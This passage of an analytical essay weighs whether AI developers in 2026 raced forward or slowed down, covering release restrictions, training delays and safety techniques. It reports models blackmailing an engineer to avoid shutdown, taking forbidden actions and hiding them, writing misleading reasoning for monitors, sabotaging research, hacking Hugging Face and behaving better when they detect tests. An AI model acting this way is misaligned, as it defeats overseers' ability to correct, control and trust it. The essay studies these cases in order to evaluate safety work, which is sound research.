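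| June 2 | Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations | 14 weeks |
| June 9 | The public gained access to Fable 5, and vetted organizations to Mythos 5 | 15 weeks |
| June 12 | All customers lost access to both, after a government order | 15 weeks |
| July 1 | Customers regained access to Fable 5 | 18 weeks |

During the restricted period, the first partners, which included Apple, Microsoft and Google, found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each flaw they fixed was one fewer for attackers to exploit when similar models became widely available. Anthropic added more organizations in June and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Engadget also quoted Anthropic's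 promise not to release the model widely without "highly robust safeguards".

A week later Anthropic judged that it had them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passes certain requests to a weaker one, Claude Opus 4.8. These include some requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and some attempts to use the model's answers to train a copy, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had initially thought the model too dangerous to release.

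The filters leave most of the model's commercial value intact. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the current restricted version scores 75.3% on a test of scientific research, and the filtered public version, Fable 5.2, scores 74.6%. Anthropic could therefore release a public version without giving up the safeguards or most of the sales. Filtering is a sensible way to handle misuse, where the danger comes from what a customer asks for. It would not help much against a model that acted on its own initiative, because there might be no suspicious request to filter.

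Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or a second model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to disable both models for every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon without specific details, and that the company understood the concern to be a way of bypassing protections. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* dates the return of Fable 5 to July 1. The episode shows that a leading developer can withdraw its best models within hours and survive nearly three weeks without them, but it is not evidence of Anthropic's caution, because the government made the decision.

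OpenAI faced a similar choice over Astra in the summer. *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards, including monitoring, alignment work and protection against abuse by hackers, and released Astra that autumn. Two companies thus built models they considered exceptionally dangerous in the wrong hands, and both put them on general sale within months, with restrictions.

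### The pause on general release

In an essay on November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. He explained that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches. It has no fixed end date and will last until Anthropic has improved the classifiers. In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay to training the company's next model.

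Anthropic's stated motive was again misuse. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the broader aim as making safety and security measures keep up with development. A company that had never thought about takeover could have made the same decision, since it would not want criminals to use its product. The pause is good evidence against the idea that companies will sell whatever they can build, but Cotra never assumed they would.

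The cost of the delays is hard to measure. Amodei called them costly, and Anthropic presumably loses a good deal of revenue when it postpones a product. It is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise suggests that investors did not regard this delay as a disaster, which makes it harder for other companies to argue that investors would punish them for waiting. One morning's trading doesn't show that investors welcome delays, though, and they may have been reacting to something else in the essay or to other news.

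### Models that only the developer uses

Keeping a model inside the company solves most of the misuse problem, because a few thousand employees are easier to vet and watch than millions of customers. It does much less to prevent a takeover by the model itself. In Cotra's scenario, the model, Alex, becomes dangerous while doing research for its developer, Magma. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview describes the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organization could tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

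Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows how differently a company may treat internal and public releases. Early signs in training pointed to a very capable model, so Anthropic reviewed its alignment for 24 hours before making an early version widely available to employees. The company had never arranged such a review before, and it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. This delay lasted only a day, but it is more relevant to Cotra's assumption than the months the public had to wait, because the motive was fear of the model itself.

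The model passed, and employees came to rely on it widely, often giving it more freedom and checking on it less than they had with earlier models. Anthropic later reported that its models had, in rare cases, taken clearly forbidden actions and, in even rarer cases, seemed to hide what they had done. It also admitted finding oversights late in its evaluation that might have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and trust too much in monitoring the model's written reasoning. It still judged the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". A day is very little time to discover such problems, particularly if the model is good at hiding them.

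Anthropic's employees gained access to Mythos Preview on February 24, the day the company's rewritten safety policy took effect. Outsiders did not know this at the time, and the most capable model in the company's latest Risk Report was Claude Opus 4.6. The public did not get an assessment of Mythos Preview until April, after about six weeks of internal use. Internal deployment has no launch date, which would give a developer a reason to finish its documents and give reporters and researchers a reason to ask for them.

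Companies have since become more careful. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Amodei did not say how long the delay lasted. The delay restricted Anthropic's own use of the model and therefore slowed its work, which a delay in public sales would not necessarily do.

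OpenAI changed its practice after unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, called for safer research environments and more monitoring of models' reasoning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: isolation while a model is being developed, alignment testing and close monitoring once employees use it, and added protections against misuse when customers get it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools because it learned that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

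Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on further capabilities. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what such waits would achieve:

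| Wait before a new model helps with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The forecasters assumed that the developer would keep to the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. They also assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. The total delay can exceed a single wait because the developer has to wait again with each new generation of models. Lifland welcomed the idea but wanted a longer period, since he thinks many years of slower progress are needed to make the risk very small.

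### Whether to stop releasing the strongest models

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies can release their strongest models safely at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies have models far more powerful than those on sale and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders expect to find a solution, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

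Mills did not name most of her sources, and interviews with two dozen people cannot show what most employees at two large companies believe. Worried employees may also have been more likely to talk to a reporter. But senior staff have said similar things publicly. Anthropic's head of alignment endorsed Amodei's warning in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and Sam Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. Some evidence of the unreleased models' power is also public. One from Anthropic produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and one from OpenAI helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

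The two companies are now debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. In one version, outsiders would benefit through narrower products for business, science or mathematics. Holding the models back would keep the most dangerous abilities away from criminals, but it would also leave a few companies with tools that nobody else has and prevent outside researchers from looking for faults in them. If the companies kept using the models to build better ones, the gap between what they have and what the public knows about would widen.

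OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic addressed the internal-only idea more directly. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," its spokesperson said, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic's answer is the right one for someone worried about takeover, but it means that the company cannot count its pause on general release as protection against takeover while employees keep using the withheld models.

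Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. An internal-only policy would reduce the pressure to do so by removing deadlines for customer releases. But it would also add pressure, because the company would need to recover the cost of a model it couldn't sell, and the obvious way would be to use it to speed up research. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. Lifland supports this power, although he expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of assessing risk is still poor.

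### Releases that nobody hears about

Outsiders can count the models companies release, but not those they quietly cancel. Suppose a company finishes 20 models, releases 16, announces that it is withholding one, and drops three without telling anyone. An outsider sees 17 models and concludes that the company held back about 6% of them, when it actually held back 20%. Even 20% may overstate how often the company withheld models for safety. If two of the three cancelled models were too expensive to run, it withheld only two of the 20 for safety, or 10%.

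Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chose to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It did not disclose this until March 2023, when it began selling access to Claude. Mowshowitz did not count this case when he named GPT-2 as the only precedent for Mythos, perhaps because Anthropic had not announced its decision at the time. Anthropic held the model back partly to avoid speeding up the race, so this case is more relevant to the assumption that developers race forward than the delays over misuse are.

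Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can check only the occasions the company has made public, which are probably the ones that reflect well on it. They cannot tell how often it considered holding back and decided not to.

Rushed testing can also go unrecorded. The public learned that GPT-4o was tested for only a week because employees talked to reporters, and a company with more loyal or more frightened staff could cut its tests just as short without anyone finding out. So it isn't clear whether the known cases make developers look more or less careful than they are. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, what it calls employee-like access. These evaluators may be able to see which launches it cancelled and how long it tested the models it released, but the public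 will benefit only if they are free to publish what they find.

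## Whether any developer has slowed its training

Cotra's racing-forward assumption is mainly about training, and a company that withholds a model from customers can still train the next one at full speed. The pace of progress is evidence of how hard developers push capability, but only cases where a developer trained less, or later, than it could have would show restraint.

### The pace of progress

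METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software, a rate of tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, or a little more than threefold a year.

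The speed surprised Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026 she guessed that the best model would reach a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. Her article *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that by March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than benchmarks. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times the task length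 that OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's figure. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates would predict. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but they don't suggest that OpenAI was holding back.

METR also studied progress inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment still changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now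 expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the time horizon. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This slowdown is unlikely to reflect restraint by developers, since Anthropic, for one, was paying a premium for short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026.

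### Small training runs

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that number to define a frontier model. A regulator who looked only at the size of training runs might at first conclude that Anthropic was limiting its models' capabilities.

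Kaplan's explanation was that better methods have contributed more to recent gains than bigger training runs. He thought that even a developer with no limit on the speed of its research might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a fifth each year, a company that never enlarged its training runs would progress as fast as one that kept its old methods and used five times as many chips every year.

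Developers also need chips for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, so the chips that a smaller run frees up don't sit idle. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Small runs are therefore no evidence against a race for capability. They do weaken laws that apply only to runs above a certain size, and Anthropic seems to accept this. Since June it has asked legislators to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post.

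### Calls to slow down

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

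No leading developer agreed to the pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he saw no effective way to pause without governments, and in May Google announced that it was training its next model, Gemini. Elon Musk signed the letter while he was setting up xAI, a new competitor. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

Altman also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and in May he told a Senate committee that it had no plans to start within six months. OpenAI rejected the letter but may still have done roughly what it asked, because the company was busy building on GPT-4. Companies can have gaps between big training runs as part of their normal schedule, so the reason for a gap matters as much as its length.

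The next large appeal came on July 28, 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government, not their own managers, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Asking for the means to slow down was a more modest request than the one in 2023. Earlier that month, the AI Futures Project had gone much further and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

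In September Amodei called for a slowdown in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. That step doesn't slow training by itself, and the other two require governments or rivals to act.

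Anthropic continued development after the essay. Its best internal model in September scored 181.8 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and its best in November scored 186.3. That rise is about as large as the one from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, public models released two months apart.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano said in November that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. Christiano had worried in 2021 that a serious effort at alignment would come too late.

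### The six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed a training run because it had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

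This kind of conduct would count against the racing-forward assumption. A leading developer held back its training because its safeguards weren't good enough, although no law required it to and no rival had promised to do the same. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect on progress is probably much smaller. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

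The estimate is so low because the company delayed a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep testing new methods and improving existing models, using the chips that the big run would have occupied. They will also know more about pretraining when the run starts in January than they did in November, so the resulting model should be somewhat better than one trained earlier, which recovers part of the lost time.

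Anthropic mainly loses the new model's help with research. If the new model would make research 6% faster than the current best one does, a 42-day delay would lose about two and a half days of progress (0.06 × 42). This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows how a six-week delay can set research back by only a few days. The estimate depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If it would make research 50% faster, the same delay would lose 21 days of progress.

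Anthropic's figures show how much a company can improve capability without a better pretrained model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
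| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Best internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In the eight months between the two Sonnet models, the capability score rose by 10.5 points even though pretraining loss did not improve. A six-week delay to pretraining does not slow that kind of progress. Anthropic's employees also already have the internal model in the last row, which scores nearly seven points higher than any model the public can use.

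The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying before it uses a new model for capabilities research can accomplish more than the six-week delay if the company repeats the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulated such waits using the AI Futures Project's model. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while the 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

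These estimates cover only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic said it wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and both could reduce the risk from the next model even if it arrives almost on schedule. Moving more than 100 people to this work for six weeks may accomplish a good deal. Outsiders cannot judge until Anthropic explains what it changed and how it decided in January that the new standard had been met.

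### Whether the delay sets a precedent

The main argument for the delay is the example it sets. Amodei believes that responsible practices spread through competition for staff. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Something like this happened with safety frameworks, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months of Anthropic. Postponing one training run also teaches a company how to do it again, which is why Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice. If rivals copied the delay, or Anthropic lengthened it when it found a serious problem, the first six weeks would matter far more than the two or three days suggest.

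The example is persuasive only if the delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The strong internal model of November makes this plausible, and OpenAI's schedule in 2023 shows that such gaps occur. Another reader replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. Anthropic's embedded evaluators might also be able to check the original schedule. A third reader wrote that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by a similar amount in the autumn, but gave no source.

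Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter. The signers evidently disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The Next Web reported that they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and they included Pinker, who has long dismissed the fear that engineers would build an all-powerful AI without safeguards.

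The delay only partly answers that criticism. It shows that Anthropic will sometimes put security and alignment ahead of its training schedule. But the signers' main complaint was about the company's research on AI that improves AI, which continues during the delay. It is also unclear from the statement whether Anthropic is less safe than its rivals or just less safe than it claims to be. Only the first would be a reason to prefer that another company lead.

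### Wanting coordination and acting alone

Nearly all the appeals since July 2026 have been for a slowdown that binds everyone. Supporting one is compatible with the racing-forward assumption, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still train as fast as possible until that happens. Cotra allowed for leaders who fear takeover but trust their rivals even less.

RogerDearnaley, one of the LessWrong readers, explained why a company might think this way. Suppose its leaders believe there is an 80% chance that things will go well if they build powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. If they also think that a slowdown by everyone would raise the chance to 90%, they should campaign for one and keep racing in the meantime. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the leaders' belief that they are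 more careful than their rivals. If two companies each believe this about themselves, both will race even though at least one of them is wrong.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers slow down together by adopting common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. They would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining loss is useful for this because developers can measure it before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning begins. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought a limit on loss would be good but other ways of slowing down would be better, partly because developers could game the measure.

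Kaplan welcomed the idea but raised a further problem. OpenAI's o3 had a worse pretraining loss than GPT-4.5, 0.902 against 0.876, but a much better capability score, 149 against 137. A limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. He also feared that a limit would push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. He would combine loss with tests of finished models and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. His first objection also applies to Anthropic's own delay, which restrains pretraining but not reinforcement learning.

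Lifland disagrees with the view that a company achieves little by stopping before others do. He favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the offer of an international agreement is serious. Development would resume, as slowly as possible, only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. He also thinks the slowdown would have to last far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not manage it alone. Amodei wants coordination with China too, but he rejects a pause. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

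David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, distrusts the request for coordination. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to protect themselves. The charge has some basis. A company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and limits on the pace of development could preserve the leaders' advantage. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, including those it uses only internally, and the proposed waiting period would apply to models well ahead of their predecessors, which the leading companies are the most likely to build. The charge is also weak against the six-week delay, which binds only Anthropic and so gives its competitors time to catch up.

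## Safety techniques in use, set against the 2022 baseline

Extra time before a training run helps only if a developer has a useful way to spend it. Cotra's seven "non-baseline" measures, which went beyond common practice in 2022, are a fixed standard for judging developers. If a developer now applies them to the models it releases, the assumption of naive safety efforts is wrong about that developer.

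Companies publish few details of how they train their products. The best evidence comes from system cards and research papers, but papers often describe experiments on older or smaller models, and a method that works in an experiment may never reach a product.

### A different way of training

Cotra's most ambitious measure was a training process that developers would have strong reason to trust even for arbitrarily powerful models, and nobody has one. The leading developers still train a model to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning to many tasks, as Magma did, but they have changed the material they use to teach a model how to behave.

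Anthropic has published a detailed account of such changes. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and not prepared the models to act on their own with software tools. They think a model in this unfamiliar position fell back on what it had learned from text, including science fiction about disobedient AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the training had partly improved how the model behaved as Claude, not how it behaved in every role.

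They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and put each copy through three tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Examples added to the training | Amount of text | Average misbehavior on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| The model resists temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
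| The same temptations, with answers that reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training the model on thousands of examples of an AI resisting temptation achieved surprisingly little. Adding the AI's reasons for resisting helped much more. Examples of the model giving advice did as well as the largest set with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user, not the model, faces the dilemma in them.

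The quality of the advice mattered. Claude wrote the dilemmas and drafted the answers, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, misbehavior rose to 19%, almost as high as with no added training.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits, in which an AI system looks for bad behavior in a wider range of situations. Training on test-like cases lowered the scores on the three tests but did not reduce misbehavior in the audits. A company that relied on this method would mostly lose its ability to detect the problem. The model trained on advice did best in the audits too.

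Anthropic has used these newer methods on every model since Claude Opus 4.5. *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in the test, which Opus 4 did up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weaker evidence than those of later models, because Anthropic had trained it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases resembling the test.

Cotra doubted that moral lessons learned early in training would last, for two reasons. A model that has read a great deal about AI training is less impressionable than a child, and an aversion to cheating would have to survive steady rewards for deception. Anthropic's results count somewhat against her view. The researchers gave a small model documents about the constitution and then put it through reinforcement learning, and the improvement lasted and even grew. But the reinforcement learning consisted of exercises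 in harmlessness and didn't repeatedly reward the model for deceiving people, so it didn't test her main worry.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more discouraging result. OpenAI trained models on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI before the later stages of training. The documents about bad behavior made the models worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the models learned to reason. In more realistic conversations and tasks, models that had read about good behavior scored about the same as those that had read about bad behavior. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so both results may be right, but together they suggest that success depends on details nobody understands well.

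Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, has become cautious too. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is hard to reconcile with the more hopeful findings of May. One possible explanation is that the advice experiment was published because it was unusually successful. Another is that the newer models do much longer and more varied tasks, which leave more room for behavior that the training didn't cover.

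Cotra also said she would be reassured if researchers correctly predicted, in many different domains, that a model would fail to learn something its training rewarded, and said what it would do instead. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that work, but say they don't fully understand why some of them do. They also don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating.

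### Training against takeover attempts

Another of Cotra's measures was to convince models that they could take over, and select against those that tried. Experiments so far have used much smaller temptations.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published an experiment on covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from a user. They wrote principles against covert action and deception and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about them before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

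Some of that improvement may have come from the models noticing the tests. After the training, their written reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be evaluating them. When the researchers changed that reasoning, covert action became less common if the model believed it was in a test and more common if it believed it was not. The experiment therefore couldn't establish how much of the reduction would carry over to real work.

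Anthropic's training of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both commercial products, comes closer to Cotra's idea. Some of the invented scenarios gave the models a chance to sabotage a rival AI or prevent their own shutdown, and the training taught them to decline. Anthropic now considers this the wrong way to address such a broad failure, because it is likely to fix the symptom and leave the cause. It still thinks direct training is sensible for narrow faults, such as vulnerability to a particular jailbreak.

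Blackmailing a fictional engineer also falls far short of seizing control from humanity. Cotra doubted ordinary adversarial training because a capable model could tell real opportunities from staged ones, and that doubt applies here too. To overcome that problem, people would have to keep up with everything the model learned or find a way to read its intentions.

### Reading a model's internals before release

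Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 mostly examined behavior. According to the system card, Anthropic ran automated audits, had employees across the company test the model, and reviewed what it did during reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger strongly doubted that the model was deceptive, but said that very little of this confidence came from the system card. A company that had unknowingly built a deceptive model might have published much the same document.

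This soon became a practical problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that the model's rate of misbehavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda attributed the drop to the model becoming far better at recognizing when it was being tested. Its training on test-like scenarios may have further improved the scores.

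To get around this, Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal state, which at each step is a long list of numbers, h. They compare the states in obvious tests with those in ordinary work to find a direction, v, along which they differ. They then replace h with h − kv, where k sets the strength of the change, and rerun the test. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some cases when its recognition of tests was weakened this way. The earlier zero was therefore partly due to the model recognizing tests, though the method is imprecise and can also disturb other parts of the model's processing.

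Anthropic devoted 65 pages of the Sonnet 4.5 system card (44% of it) to alignment, including 26 on the model's internals. Cotra described nothing like this in Magma's routine.

By 2026 Anthropic could also translate some of the numbers into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. One copy receives an internal state and writes a description of it. The other tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the state.

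In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An auditor who read only its written reasoning would have missed these cases. The method also helped automated investigators find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, even without access to its training data.

The training does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Two copies could in principle develop a private code, or the description could mix real information with invention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by independent methods. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, concludes that the technique belongs in audits as a source of hypotheses, provided that someone verifies them. This is a more modest use than Cotra had in mind. She wanted developers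 to understand a model well enough to select for the right motives, or to decide whether to deploy it.

The need for such methods is growing because developers have relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The interpretability team has moved away from its goal of fully understanding how a network works and now favors work that could help within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehavior that a model never puts into words.

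Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also turned toward practical uses after disappointing results with a popular method for splitting a model's internals into separate features. Both teams have become more useful to today's model auditors, but they may also have reduced the chance that anyone will have the thorough understanding Cotra hoped for by the time models become much more dangerous.

### Sabotage tests and models that recognize them

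Google and the British government have built tests specifically for sabotage. *Gram* (2026), from Google DeepMind, put Gemini models in 17 simulated workplaces where sabotage would help them reach a goal. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Much of this seemed to be overeagerness, in which a model pursued its goal too hard or took role-playing too far. Overeagerness is less worrying than a secret plan, but an overeager model with access to important systems could still do a lot of damage.

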